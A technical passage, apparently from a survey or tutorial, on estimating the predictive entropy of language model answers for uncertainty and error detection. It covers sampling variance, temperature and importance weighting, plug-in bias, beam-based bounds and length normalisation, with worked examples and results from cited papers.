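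They also measured how much the choice matters. They sampled answers at temperature 1, without top-k or top-p trimming, from versions of GPT-2 and from two chat models, Tülu 3 (8 billion parameters) and Gemma 2 (9 billion). Each of the eight configurations used 512 prompts. GPT-2 continued the openings of film reviews, with 4,000 answers per prompt, while the chat models followed general instructions, with 100 answers per prompt. They cut answers off at 256 tokens, or at 50 in one configuration.

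The median variance of the chain-rule entropy estimate, as a share of the sequence-level estimate's variance, was 63% across prompts (interquartile range 51% to 80%). At the median, ten answers scored by the chain rule are therefore as precise as about sixteen scored by surprisal. The chain-rule estimate had the lower variance on 99.8% of prompts, so the cancellation in the city example seems to be rare in text of this length. It could be more common in short factual answers, where one early token may decide everything that follows, but these prompts don't test that case specifically.

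Fitting the coefficient barely changed the median ratio for entropy, from 0.633 to 0.630. On the ten prompts where the chain-rule estimate was noisier, fitting made it slightly worse, raising the median ratio from 1.05 to 1.09. Fitting was more useful for KL divergence. The token-by-token estimator had higher variance on 1.5% of all prompts and on 12.3% of the Tülu 3 prompts. On the prompts where its variance was higher, fitting lowered the median ratio from 1.13 to 0.97. The plain chain-rule estimate is therefore a sensible default for predictive entropy when the full distributions are available, although no theorem guarantees that it has lower variance.

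A reduction of this size is useful when a program needs many entropy estimates. In *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning*, Ahmed and Singh (2026) adjust each next-token choice according to the expected entropy of the text that would follow it. They judged plain sampled estimates far too noisy for this, so they developed a Rao-Blackwellised estimator.

### The steadier estimate can be the worse error detector

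A precise estimate of entropy is not necessarily the best guide to whether a particular output is wrong. Malinin and Gales compared surprisal with next-token entropy on ensembles of ten translation models and six speech recognition models. For each input, they used only the best output found by beam search, the non-random version of the beam sampling mentioned earlier. They scored it by its surprisal and by the next-token entropies along it, both divided by length. Neither score is a proper estimate of predictive entropy, because each uses a single output that the program didn't draw at random.

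They measured success by the prediction rejection ratio. To calculate it, they rank the outputs from most to least uncertain, replace them one by one with the correct reference, and plot the remaining error against the share replaced. A useless score gives, on average, a straight line down to zero, while a perfect score gives a curve that drops faster because the largest errors are replaced first. The ratio is the area between the actual curve and the straight line, divided by the corresponding area for a perfect score. It is 100% for a perfect score, 0% for a useless one, and negative if the score tends to be higher for good outputs.

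For example, suppose one of four outputs is wrong and the other three are right. The ratio is 100% if the wrong output ranks as the most uncertain, 33% if it ranks second, −33% if third and −100% if last. When every output is either right or wrong, as in this example, the ratio equals 2 × AUROC − 1. Malinin and Gales instead graded errors by the share of wrong words for speech and by the overlap score BLEU for translation, so their figures don't convert directly into AUROCs.

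| Test set | Surprisal of the output (%) | Next-token entropies along it (%) |
|---|---|---|
| English to German | 45.8 | 28.1 |
| English to French | 39.0 | 25.9 |
| Clean read speech | 65.9 | 61.2 |
| Harder read speech | 71.7 | 68.8 |
| Recorded meetings | 66.8 | 57.2 |

Surprisal did better on all five. Malinin and Gales's explanation is that next-token entropy includes the probabilities of tokens the model didn't produce, which are partly irrelevant to the quality of the output it did produce. The example with independent tokens is an extreme case, because the chain-rule value is 0.650 both for an answer with probability 0.81 and for one with probability 0.01. Since the value is the same for every answer, it estimates the entropy without error but can't distinguish these two answers.

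This also fits the differences between tasks. A sentence usually has many acceptable translations, so a translation model spreads its probability over them, and next-token entropy is high even when the translation is good. A clean recording has one correct transcript, and the speech models were mostly very confident, so little probability was left on other tokens to distort the score. On the meeting recordings, which differed from the training data, the speech models were less confident and the gap widened to almost ten points.

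The figures for translation are low partly because BLEU, like other overlap scores, handles paraphrase poorly. But that affects any uncertainty score, so it doesn't obviously explain why next-token entropy is affected more.

Malinin and Gales found a smaller gap in the same direction when they looked for individual wrong words in the speech transcripts. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which is higher when the flagged tokens include more of the real errors and fewer false alarms. Token surprisal scored 36.3% against 34.7% for next-token entropy on clean speech, and 74.6% against 71.7% on the meetings. Next-token entropy indicates how likely an error is at a position, while surprisal indicates how likely the token actually produced there is to be wrong.

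The advantage largely disappeared when the task was to recognise unfamiliar inputs instead of bad outputs. In distinguishing meeting recordings from the kind of read speech the models were trained on, surprisal had an AUROC of 97.6% and next-token entropy 97.5%. In translation, surprisal was better at recognising transcripts of spoken English (71.8% against 65.7%), but the two were almost level on sentences with scrambled words (82.7% and 82.2%).

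Surprisal has an advantage when the score describes the same output that the user will read, but these comparisons don't imply that it is better when a program averages over K sampled answers. In the usual question-answering test, the graded answer is a separate one, such as the low-temperature answer that Farquhar and colleagues use. Whether the K samples contain improbable tokens doesn't affect whether that answer is right, so the extra variation in the sequence-level estimate is noise. The chain-rule estimate should usually rank questions slightly better at small K, and the two estimates should converge as K grows.

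## Sampling error, temperature and the number of answers

The typical error of the estimate depends on K and on how much the sequence surprisal varies from answer to answer. Write S for the surprisal of one sampled answer. If the K draws are independent, their variances add up, so the variance of the sequence-level estimate is

Var(Ĥ) = (1/K²) × K × Var(S) = Var(S) / K

The standard error is the square root of this. It falls with √K, so halving it takes four times as many answers.

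The model in the earlier example answers Paris with probability 0.5, Rome with 0.4 and London with 0.1. The variance of its surprisal is the mean squared surprisal, 1.106, minus the squared entropy, 0.890, which gives 0.216. The standard deviation is therefore 0.465 nats for one draw, 0.21 for an average of five and 0.15 for an average of ten. The entropy is 0.943 nats, so an estimate from ten draws is typically off by about 16%. Reducing the standard error to 0.05 nats would take 87 draws.

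### Rare answers cause most of the error

| Answer | Probability | Share of the entropy | Share of the variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 0.5 | 37% | 14.5% |
| Rome | 0.4 | 39% | 0.1% |
| London | 0.1 | 24% | 85.4% |

London has a tenth of the probability but causes most of the variance, because its surprisal is far from the average and variance depends on the square of that distance. Kuhn and colleagues say entropy is hard to estimate by sampling because of such improbable sentences.

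Long, rare answers make sampling error much worse. Suppose a model answers "Paris" with probability 0.99 and otherwise produces one of a vast number of rambling sentences, each with a surprisal of 30 nats. The entropy is 0.31 nats, nearly all of it from the rambling sentences. Ten draws contain no rambling sentences 90% of the time, and the estimate is then 0.01 nats. A single rambling sentence among the ten raises the estimate to 3.0 nats, so no set of ten draws gives an estimate near 0.31.

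A user can estimate the standard error from the sample by dividing the standard deviation of the K surprisals by √K. The result is too small when the sample lacks rare answers. For example, the draws Paris, Rome, Paris, Rome, Paris give an entropy estimate of 0.782 with a calculated standard error of 0.055, but the true entropy differs from the estimate by 0.161, about three times the standard error.

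In principle, the entropy can even be infinite. *A Probability-Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models* (Tan, Valvoda and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that writes only the letter "a", where a string of t letters has probability 1/log₂(t+1) − 1/log₂(t+2). These probabilities add up to 1, so the model always stops, but they shrink so slowly that the average surprisal is infinite. An estimate from this model would tend to grow with K instead of converging.

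Transformers, the usual architecture for language models, can't do this, because their probability of stopping never falls below some positive minimum. Tan and colleagues prove that a transformer's entropy is finite and that the chance of an error above any fixed size shrinks exponentially as K grows. A token limit also keeps the entropy finite for any model.

### How many answers are enough

Tan and colleagues apply Chebyshev's inequality to average surprisal. The inequality implies that the chance of the estimate missing the entropy by ε or more is at most Var(S)/(Kε²). Calculating this bound requires knowing the variance, or at least an upper limit on it.

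Aichberger and colleagues prove a bound that uses the range of the surprisals instead. If the log-probability of every possible answer lies between a and b, the error is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ whenever

K ≥ (b − a)² / (2ε²) × ln(2/δ)

For the three capitals, b − a is 1.61 nats. By this bound, 478 draws are enough to keep the error within 0.1 nats with 95% probability. Chebyshev's inequality gives 433 draws, and the usual normal approximation gives about 83.

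The gap arises because the bound has to hold for every distribution with the same range, including the worst, so the number of draws it gives is sufficient but not necessary. For free text the range can be very large, since some possible answers are extremely improbable. With a range of 100 nats, the bound gives about 18,400 draws to get within 1 nat. If the standard deviation of the surprisal were 10 nats, about 384 would be enough. Aichberger and colleagues use the bound to argue that entropy is harder to estimate than the probability of the single most likely answer. The bound doesn't prove this, because the number of draws actually needed may be much smaller.

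Their simulation is more direct evidence. They built artificial models with 20 tokens and answers of length 4, which makes 160,000 possible answers, few enough to calculate the entropy exactly. They drew the next-token distributions at random so that two tokens usually share most of the probability, as is common in real language models. Across 2,000 such models, the entropy estimate varied widely with few samples and still varied substantially with more. The settings imply an average entropy of about 4.9 nats and a standard error of about 0.7 nats for ten draws. In further runs with 20 or 100 tokens and lengths from 2 to 4, the variance grew with both vocabulary size and answer length.

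Detecting errors takes less precision than measuring entropy, because only the ranking of the questions matters. Suppose the true entropies of different questions have the same standard deviation as the surprisals of the answers to one question. The correlation between the estimate and the true entropy is then √(K/(K+1)) for K answers, which is 0.71 for one answer, 0.91 for five, 0.95 for ten and 0.98 for twenty, so most of the gain comes from the first few answers. Consistent with this, Kuhn and colleagues tried up to 20 answers per question with three models on CoQA, a set of questions about given passages, and saw no significant improvement beyond ten.

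### Plug-in estimates are too low

The errors discussed so far average out to zero. A plug-in estimate, which computes the entropy of a distribution rebuilt from the sample, also has a systematic error. Let f be the observed frequencies of the answers in a sample. The sequence-level estimate is the average of −ln p over those same answers, which splits exactly into two parts:

Ĥ = H(f) + KL(f ‖ p)

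H(f) is the plug-in estimate, which comes from counting answers, and the KL divergence measures how far the observed frequencies are from the true probabilities. A KL divergence is never negative, so the plug-in estimate can't exceed the sequence-level estimate from the same draws. For Paris, Rome, Paris, Rome, Paris, the plug-in estimate is 0.673 and the KL divergence is 0.109, which add up to the sequence-level estimate of 0.782. Since the sequence-level estimate is right on average, the plug-in estimate is too low on average, by the expected KL divergence. For the three capitals, the plug-in estimate averages 0.718 nats with five draws and 0.831 with ten, against a true value of 0.943.

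The bias can be far larger when there are many possible answers, because the plug-in estimate from K samples cannot exceed ln K, which is 2.30 nats for ten samples. The entropy would be 6.9 nats for a model with a thousand equally likely answers and 13.8 nats for one with a million. Ten samples would nearly always give a plug-in estimate of 2.30 nats in both cases, whereas the sequence-level estimate would be exact after one sample, since every answer has the same surprisal.

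Some plug-in estimates use the model's probabilities instead of counts. They rescale the probabilities of the distinct sampled answers to add up to 1. The limit of ln K still applies, and the average for five draws from the capitals example is 0.731, hardly better than counting. Rescaling also discards the combined probability of the sampled answers, which is useful information. If it is 0.05, the other 95% is on answers that weren't sampled, but this doesn't affect the estimate.

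### What temperature does to the estimate

Sampling at a temperature other than 1 changes how often each answer appears. If each capital is a single token, a temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities and rescales them, which gives Paris 0.595, Rome 0.381 and London 0.024. As with trimmed sampling, the entropy estimate depends on which probabilities the program uses to score the answers.

| Sampling and scoring | Average with unlimited draws | Standard deviation of one draw |
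|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1, original probabilities | 0.943 | 0.465 |
| Temperature 0.5, original probabilities | 0.816 | 0.256 |
| Temperature 0.5, sharpened probabilities | 0.765 | 0.512 |
| Temperature 0.5, original probabilities, weighted | 0.943 | 1.375 |
| Temperature 2, original probabilities, weighted | 0.943 | 0.144 |

The value 0.816 is a cross-entropy, which results from the same mismatch that trimming causes, and 0.765 is the entropy of the sharpened distribution. Only 0.943 is the model's entropy at temperature 1.

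For answers of several tokens, the program sharpens each next-token distribution separately, which isn't the same as sharpening the distribution over whole answers. In the earlier example, a model names Boston, New York and New Orleans with probability 1/3 each. Sharpening the distribution over whole answers would leave these probabilities unchanged. But when each token is sharpened separately, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability that the first token is "New" from 2/3 to 0.8, so Boston's probability drops to 0.2 and those of the other two cities rise to 0.4 each.

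Importance weighting corrects the mismatch. If q is the distribution that produced the answers, each surprisal gets a weight equal to the ratio of the two probabilities:

Ĥ_w = (1/K) Σᵢ [p(yᵢ | x) / q(yᵢ | x)] × (−ln p(yᵢ | x))

The factor q cancels in the expectation, so the weighted average is unbiased. At temperature 0.5, the weights are 0.84 for Paris, 1.05 for Rome and 4.2 for London. London appears in only one draw in 42 but contributes 9.67 nats each time. The standard deviation of one draw triples to 1.375, so the weighted estimate needs almost nine times as many draws as ordinary sampling for the same precision.

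The last row of the table shows that weighting can also reduce the variance. At temperature 2, London appears more often and gets a smaller weight, and the standard deviation falls to 0.144. Such a reduction is unlikely for long answers, because an answer's weight is the product of its tokens' weights. If an answer had twenty independent tokens, each distributed like the three capitals, the squared weight at temperature 0.5 would average about 100. By a common rule of thumb, a hundred weighted draws would then give about the same precision as one ordinary draw.

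Weighting can't correct for top-k or top-p sampling, because an answer that is never sampled can't be weighted. If top-p sampling removes London, the weighted average tends to 0.713 and omits London's 0.230 nats.

The theorem of Aichberger and colleagues also covers the weighted estimate. The required number of draws grows by a factor of C², where C is the largest possible weight. In this example, that factor is about 18 at temperature 0.5. However, the proof wrongly assumes that every weighted log-probability lies between aC and bC, which are −9.67 and −2.91 here. The value for Paris is −0.58, which is outside that range. Replacing b − a with −a, the largest surprisal, gives a valid bound. The original proof is sound when C = 1.

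Their paper also gives conflicting accounts of what a lower temperature did in the simulation. The text reports a higher variance, while one figure caption reports a lower variance and some bias. The table shows that the variance can move either way, because a lower temperature raises the standard deviation from 0.465 to 1.375 with weights and reduces it to 0.256 without them.

### Why a biased estimate can detect errors better

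Kuhn and colleagues compared sampling temperatures on CoQA and TriviaQA, and found that semantic entropy and length-normalised predictive entropy detected errors best at 0.5 on both datasets. They do not make this claim for the plain estimate. They explain that a higher temperature makes the sampled answers more diverse but less accurate. At 1.5, many of the answers on CoQA were nonsensical combinations of words from the passage. They add that earlier work probably made predictive entropy look worse than it is by sampling at temperature 1. Aichberger and colleagues tuned the temperature for each dataset, using held-out questions to choose between 0.5, 1 and 1.5.

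A worse estimate of the entropy can give a better warning of errors, for at least two reasons.

Cooling without weights makes the estimate less noisy, which can outweigh the bias. For the three capitals, the cross-entropy at temperature 0.5 is 0.127 nats too low, but with five draws the biased estimate has a root-mean-square error of 0.171 nats, against 0.208 for the unbiased one. With ten draws the errors are almost equal, at 0.150 and 0.147, and with more draws the unbiased estimate is better. The biased estimate compares even more favourably when the goal is to rank questions, because a bias that is the same for every question doesn't affect the AUROC.

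The entropy at temperature 1 may also be the wrong quantity to estimate. Suppose a model answers one question correctly with probability 0.95 and spreads the other 0.05 over rambling sentences with a surprisal of 20 nats each. On a second question, it gives each of two answers with probability 0.5. The entropies are 1.05 and 0.69 nats, so the model appears less certain on the question it can answer. At temperature 0.5, the rambling sentences almost vanish. The cross-entropy falls to about 0.1 nats or less for the first question and stays at 0.69 for the second, which ranks them correctly. The graded answer usually comes from greedy decoding or a low temperature, where such sentences rarely appear.

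Too little diversity among the sampled answers also makes uncertainty estimates worse. Kuhn and colleagues tried multinomial beam sampling, which concentrates on high-probability answers, and measured diversity as one minus the average word overlap (ROUGE-L) between answers. Beam sampling gave a diversity of 0.258 and an AUROC of 0.735 for semantic entropy, compared with 0.490 and 0.758 for ordinary sampling.

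### Using only the most probable answers

Deterministic beam search returns a list of different, highly probable answers. Averaging their surprisals doesn't estimate the entropy, because the average weights every answer equally, whatever its probability. But the list can give a lower bound on the entropy, since we know the exact probability of every answer on it.

Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026), in *Probabilities Are All You Need*, use such a limit as an uncertainty score, which they call PRO. If p₁ to p_K are the probabilities of the K most probable answers, in descending order, the score is

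PRO = −ln p_K − Σᵢ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / p_K)

The formula can be rearranged as a sum of two parts. The first is the sum of the exact terms −p ln p for the K answers. The second is the remaining probability multiplied by −ln p_K, the lowest surprisal any other answer could have, since none is more probable than the last one on the list. For the three capitals, PRO is 0.693 with one answer, 0.805 with two and 0.943 with all three.

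This is a lower limit only if the list contains the most probable answers, which beam search doesn't guarantee. If beam search found Rome and London but missed Paris, the score would be 1.75, almost twice the entropy.

Nguyen and colleagues generated ten answers per question with diverse beam search, a variant of beam search that discourages similar answers, and kept those with a probability above a threshold. They tuned the threshold on about 100 questions for each combination of model and dataset. Across five Gemma, Llama 2 and Falcon models and three question datasets, PRO averaged an AUROC of 0.739, compared with 0.715 for the surprisal of the most probable answer alone.

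The advantage is less general than it appears from the average, because two of the fifteen combinations, both with Llama 2 13B, account for two thirds of it. In five others, the tuned probability threshold was above 0.5, so at most one answer could pass, and PRO's AUROC was within 0.002 of the single-answer score's.

The same comparison gives an average AUROC of only 0.600 for "predictive entropy", but Nguyen and colleagues calculate this by adding up −p ln p over the beam search answers, not by estimating it from K sampled answers. Their sum ignores the rest of the distribution, so an uncertain model can score lower than a confident one. Ten answers with probability 0.001 each give a total of 0.07 nats, although 99% of the probability is elsewhere, while a confident model with answers at 0.9 and 0.05 gets 0.24. The 0.600 is therefore no evidence against predictive entropy proper.

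### Accounting for answers that never appeared

The probability of everything outside the sample is 1 minus the combined probability of the different answers in the sample. *On the Role of Unobserved Sequences on Sample-based Uncertainty Quantification for LLMs* (Kunitomo-Jacquin, Marrese-Taylor and Fukuda, 2025) proposes this leftover probability as an uncertainty score in its own right.

The calculation only works if each answer's probability includes the probability of the end token. In the paper's example, a model is asked where the Sistine Chapel is. It answers "vatican" with probability 0.48 and "vatican city" with probability 0.32, which leaves 0.2 for all other answers. Without the end token, "vatican" would get 0.8, so the two probabilities would add up to 1.12 and leave a negative probability for all other answers.

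They tested the score with Falcon-40B-instruct on 500 TriviaQA questions, asking for either brief answers or full sentences. It detected errors about as well as length-normalised predictive entropy, and its AUROC held up even with a single sampled answer. A version with length-normalised probabilities and no end token did worst, and it got worse as the number of answers grew.

With one sampled answer, the leftover probability is 1 − p, which ranks questions exactly as the surprisal −ln p does, so it adds nothing new. With more answers, it misses some uncertainty, as Kunitomo-Jacquin and colleagues acknowledge. If a model gives two answers probability 0.5 each and both appear in the sample, the leftover probability is 0.

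*Evidential Semantic Entropy for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (Kunitomo-Jacquin, Marrese-Taylor and colleagues, 2026) combines the leftover probability with semantic entropy, which groups answers by meaning. In the paper's example, the question is for whose coronation William Walton wrote the march "Crown Imperial". The sample contains George VI in two spellings with a combined probability of 0.5, and "queen elizabeth ii", "queen elizabeth" and "edward viii" with 0.1 each, so the leftover is 0.2. In a second scenario, the probabilities of the sampled answers are halved and the leftover is 0.6. Rescaling the sampled answers' probabilities to sum to 1 makes the two scenarios identical, so the semantic entropy is 1.07 nats in both.

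The new method divides the possible meanings into five: George VI, Elizabeth II, any other Queen Elizabeth, Edward VIII, and everything else. The vague answer "queen elizabeth" could mean either of the two Elizabeth options, so the method splits its 0.1 equally between them. It then splits the leftover equally between all five meanings instead of rescaling. In the first scenario, this gives probabilities of 0.54, 0.19, 0.09, 0.14 and 0.04, with an entropy of 1.27 nats. In the second scenario, the entropy is 1.52 nats because the leftover is larger.

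Two of their real examples show why this can help. Falcon-40B-instruct wrongly named Charles Dickens as the creator of Sergeant Cuff (it was Wilkie Collins) and correctly gave "albedo" as the term for the reflectivity of a heavenly body. The sampled answers to each question all agreed, so semantic entropy was 0 for both. The leftovers were 0.20 for the wrong answer and 0.10 for the right one, and the new scores were 0.33 and 0.19 nats.

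Kunitomo-Jacquin and colleagues tested the method on ten Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral models and four datasets, with five short sampled answers per question. The average AUROCs over the 40 combinations are:

| Score | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Evidential semantic entropy | 0.793 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.775 |
| Leftover probability alone | 0.756 |
| Predictive entropy | 0.750 |

The gain over semantic entropy is small but fairly consistent. It is unclear how much of the gain comes from the leftover, because the new method also groups answers differently and allows for vague ones.

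The score still doesn't estimate the full entropy, because it counts all unseen meanings as one. Five unrelated answers therefore make six options, and the score can't exceed ln 6, or 1.79 nats. It reached that limit, with a leftover of 0.998, when Falcon-40B-instruct was asked which mountain's peak is farthest from the Earth's centre. For long answers, the leftover is close to 1 in almost any sample, so the method overestimates uncertainty even when the model can answer correctly.

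## Answer length and length normalisation

Long answers tend to raise predictive entropy, whether or not they are correct. Each token adds minus the logarithm of its probability to the sequence surprisal, which is never negative because no probability exceeds 1. Twenty tokens with probability 0.95 each add up to 1.03 nats, while a one-token guess with probability 0.5 has a surprisal of 0.69 nats. A model that answers in full sentences can therefore look less certain than one that answers in single words, even if it is correct more often.

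This is only a tendency. An answer's total surprisal can't fall as the answer continues, but a long answer can still be more probable than a different short one. In the earlier example, "Charles Darwin" was more probable than "Darwin". Kuhn and colleagues state that surprisal grows linearly with length and attribute this to the conditional independence of the tokens. The growth doesn't require independence, since the product rule holds for any distribution, and it is linear only if the average surprisal per token stays about the same throughout the answer.

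Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025), in *UNCERTAINTY-LINE*, measured the trend by fitting a straight line to uncertainty scores against output length. They used three open models of 8 to 9 billion parameters and eight test sets of translation into English. The slope for the plain sequence-level estimate was positive in all 24 combinations, from 0.16 to 0.59 (they rescaled scores and lengths, so only the relative sizes matter). Translation quality changed much less with length, with slopes no larger than 0.18 in absolute value on any of three automatic quality scores. They write that most of these quality slopes are not statistically significant, but 45 of the 72 they list have p-values below 0.05.

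### Dividing by the number of tokens

The usual remedy is length-normalised predictive entropy, which divides each answer's surprisal by its number of tokens before averaging. If the i-th answer has Tᵢ tokens, the score is

Ĥ_LN = (1/K) Σᵢ (1/Tᵢ) × [−ln p(yᵢ | x)]

Each term is the average token surprisal of one answer. Equivalently, it is minus the logarithm of the geometric mean of the token probabilities.

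Machine translation researchers already divided log-probability by length to choose between translations. Beam search produces several candidates, and the most probable one is often too short because every extra word lowers the probability. *What Do You Get When You Cross Beam Search with Nucleus Sampling?* (2021) describes the standard fix of ranking candidates by average log-probability instead of the total, and found that this slightly improved the output overall. Malinin and Gales applied the same division to uncertainty so that they could compare outputs of different lengths, and justified it by analogy with the entropy rate.

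The entropy rate of an endless text is the entropy of its first n tokens divided by n, in the limit as n grows. One way to apply this to answers, which end, is to imagine the model answering the same question over and over, with end tokens separating the answers. The entropy rate of that endless stream is the predictive entropy divided by the average answer length, H(Y | x) / E[T].

Length-normalised predictive entropy is a different quantity, because it averages the ratios instead of dividing the averages. Suppose one sampled answer has 2 tokens and a surprisal of 2 nats, and another has 20 tokens and 4 nats:

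(2/2 + 4/20) / 2 = 0.60

(2 + 4) / (2 + 20) = 0.27

The first calculation weights each answer equally, and the short answer contributes five sixths of the score. The second weights each token equally, and only this one estimates the entropy rate of the stream.

The normalised score is also not the entropy of any distribution over answers. Dividing the surprisal by T is the same as replacing the probability p with p^(1/T), and the new values don't add up to 1. In the earlier example with three equally likely cities, "Boston" has two tokens and the other two answers have three, counting end tokens. The new values are 0.58, 0.69 and 0.69, which add up to 1.96. In *UMPIRE*, Lau, Dao and colleagues (2026) make the related point that, after normalisation, the probability in the formula for their own uncertainty score is no longer the one the model used to sample the answer.

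Entropy depends only on the probabilities of the answers, but the normalised score also depends on how many tokens they contain. In the earlier example with three capitals, the entropy is 0.943 nats however the model phrases its answers. The normalised score is 0.47 if each answer has two tokens and 0.09 if each has ten. Two models with identical distributions over answers can also get different normalised scores if they split the same words into tokens differently.

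### How division can hide doubt

In factual answers, uncertainty is often concentrated in one or two tokens, and the rest is predictable wording. Dividing by length makes sense if uncertainty is spread evenly over the answer, but in these cases the predictable tokens lower the average. Ignoring end tokens, the one-token answer "Paris" with probability 0.5 scores 0.69 nats per token. A six-token sentence with probability 0.5 at one token and 0.99 at each of the other five has a slightly higher total, 0.74 nats, but scores only 0.12 per token. A one-token answer with probability 0.85 scores 0.16, so the sentence is rated as more certain even though one of its tokens had a probability of only 0.5.

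Even counting the end token in the length changes the scores. If that token has probability 1, including it halves the score for "Paris" to 0.35 but lowers the sentence's score only from 0.12 to 0.11.

A simple model shows how both the total and the average can go wrong. Suppose each of four answers has one key token that decides whether it is right, and the wording adds 0.05 nats per token. The key token has probability 0.8 in two of the answers and 0.5 in the other two.

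| Answer | Total surprisal | Surprisal per token | Total minus 0.05 per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 tokens, key token 0.8 | 0.47 | 0.095 | 0.22 |
| 20 tokens, key token 0.8 | 1.22 | 0.061 | 0.22 |
| 5 tokens, key token 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.189 | 0.69 |
| 20 tokens, key token 0.5 | 1.69 | 0.085 | 0.69 |

If the first two answers are right and the last two wrong, the total and the average each rank three of the four wrong-right pairs correctly, for an AUROC of 0.75. The total wrongly ranks the long confident answer as more uncertain than the short doubtful one, while the average wrongly ranks the long doubtful answer as less uncertain than the short confident one. Subtracting the wording's contribution ranks every pair correctly.

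Some of this overcorrection appears in real data. In the translation tests by Vashurin and colleagues, length-normalised predictive entropy fell significantly with length in 14 of the 24 combinations and rose significantly in none. The slopes were much smaller than those of the plain estimate, so dividing by length removed most of the trend but often left a smaller one in the opposite direction.

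### When division helps and when it harms

The strongest results in favour of division come from Malinin and Gales. They repeated their error-detection test on translation and speech recognition, scoring each output by its surprisal with and without dividing by length. The figures are prediction rejection ratios, where 100% is perfect and 0% is useless. (The normalised figures differ slightly from the ones given earlier for the same test sets, because they come from a separate comparison.)

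| Test set | Total surprisal (%) | Surprisal per token (%) |
|---|---|---|
| English to German, news | 30.7 | 46.6 |
| Clean read speech | 56.3 | 68.5 |
| Harder read speech | 54.4 | 76.0 |
| Recorded meetings | 26.6 | 66.8 |

These gains are large, but the error measure probably contributed to them. For speech, it was the share of wrong words, which is a rate, so a per-token score suits it. A question-answering test usually marks the whole answer right or wrong, and one wrong name is enough to make a long answer wrong.

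Dividing by length also improved detection of most kinds of unfamiliar input. For a system trained to translate English into German, the AUROC for detecting transcripts of spoken English rose from 55.5% to 74.1%. For French input, however, it fell from 50.9% to 21.7%, far worse than chance. The system tended to copy foreign sentences into its output with high confidence. Malinin and Gales suggest that a long sentence is more likely to contain a token that the system fails to copy, which produces a burst of uncertainty, and that dividing by length masks this burst. This is the same dilution as in the "Paris" sentence. They call French the only exception, but the AUROC also fell slightly, from 37.1% to 34.9%, for German input, which the system also copied.

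Kuhn and colleagues were more cautious about averaging log-probabilities, which they say has "little theoretical justification" so far, despite its empirical success. In their view, normalising means assuming that an answer's expected uncertainty doesn't depend on its length. That assumption fails when longer answers are more uncertain, for example when the task calls for a short phrase and the model produces a long, rambling answer.

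In their experiments, normalisation had a large effect on CoQA and none on TriviaQA. They attribute the difference to the reference answers, which are single words or very short phrases in TriviaQA but vary in length in CoQA. If every answer had the same number of tokens, dividing by length would rescale all the scores equally and leave the AUROC unchanged. The TriviaQA result is therefore not evidence that normalisation is harmless in general.

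Later results conflict. Aichberger and colleagues found that the surprisal of a single greedy answer detected errors best without normalisation, even on tasks where answer length varied widely. Their explanation is that most tokens have high probability, so a sum gives more weight to the few improbable tokens, which are the informative ones.

*Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* reports that normalisation was harmful in practically every setting except one. The exception was a test of whether uncertainty rises as the experimenters shuffle more of the words in a source passage. But the paper's own question-answering results are less one-sided. They give the share of tests in which each score ranked among the top three of 14, with several model judges marking the answers:

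| Score | Not normalised | Normalised |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive entropy | 0% | 0% |
| Surprisal of one answer | 38% | 13% |
| Semantic entropy | 13% | 56% |

Length normalisation hurt the single-answer score but greatly improved semantic entropy, so the general conclusion doesn't hold for every measure. It made no visible difference to predictive entropy here, though a top-three count misses any changes further down the ranking.

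In the same comparison, answer length alone, which uses no probabilities, ranked in the top three in 31% of tests. Length can evidently carry information about correctness, although it can also bias the marking. The plain estimate's tendency to grow with length may therefore be partly useful, and a correction that removes it entirely can make error detection worse.

Lau and colleagues recommend raw probabilities for short answers and length-normalised ones for long answers. Their score, for models that take images, audio or video as well as text, includes the average of 1 − p over the sampled answers, where p is an answer's probability. On five sets of short-answer questions about images, normalising p changed the AUROC by at most 0.01, in either direction. They normalise p for long outputs because the raw value becomes vanishingly small.

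That reason applies less to predictive entropy. When p is tiny, 1 − p is almost exactly 1 for every answer, so the scores are nearly identical. The surprisal −ln p keeps growing as p shrinks, so an answer at 50 nats still scores differently from one at 100. Lau and colleagues also tested outputs averaging 1,740 tokens, most of it reasoning, where length-normalised entropy had AUROCs of 0.70 and 0.67 on two datasets. They don't report results for unnormalised entropy, so these figures don't establish that dividing by length helped.

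### Subtracting the effect of length

In the table of four invented answers, subtracting the cost of the wording worked better than dividing. The difficulty is that nobody knows this cost in advance. Vashurin and colleagues estimate it by regression. They collect outputs from one model on one task, record each output's uncertainty score u and length T, and fit the straight line that best predicts the score from the length:

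û = αT + β

The corrected score is the residual, u − û, which measures how much more uncertain an output is than usual for its length. This step needs no marked answers. For the four invented answers, the fitted slope is exactly 0.05, and the residuals are −0.24 for both confident answers and +0.24 for both doubtful ones.

The method works there because uncertainty and length are unrelated. If all the confident answers had 5 tokens and all the uncertain ones had 20, the line would pass through both groups, every residual would be zero, and the correction would remove the whole signal.

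To avoid this, they use a second version for tasks where quality depends on length. It fits another line, q̂ = δT + γ, to the quality of marked outputs and subtracts that as well:

corrected score = u − û − q̂

If longer outputs tend to be worse, q̂ falls with length, so subtracting it makes the score rise with length again. This version also requires some marked examples. Because u is in nats and q̂ might be a share of correct answers, the two need to be put on a common scale before subtracting.

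The table below gives prediction rejection ratios in per cent. The translation rows average the published results over the eight test sets, with quality measured by COMET, a learned scorer. The published results for GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, use the second version.

| Model and task | Plain estimate | Plain, with regression | Length-normalised | Length-normalised, with regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
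| Llama 3.1 8B, translation | 29 | 34 | 43 | 45 |
| Gemma 2 9B, translation | 30 | 38 | 42 | 43 |
| EuroLLM 9B, translation | 35 | 43 | 29 | 30 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 35 | 35 | 34 | 36 |
| Gemma 2 9B, GSM8K | 39 | 40 | 36 | 37 |

Regression improved the plain estimate for all three translation models, most of all where the plain estimate was nearly useless. On Finnish to English, it raised Llama's figure from 8% to 32%. Division did better than regression for Llama and Gemma but made the estimate worse for EuroLLM, so the best correction differed between models on the same task. The results also depended on how the translations were scored. With MetricX, another learned scorer, EuroLLM's average rose from 22% to 27% with division and to 38% with regression.

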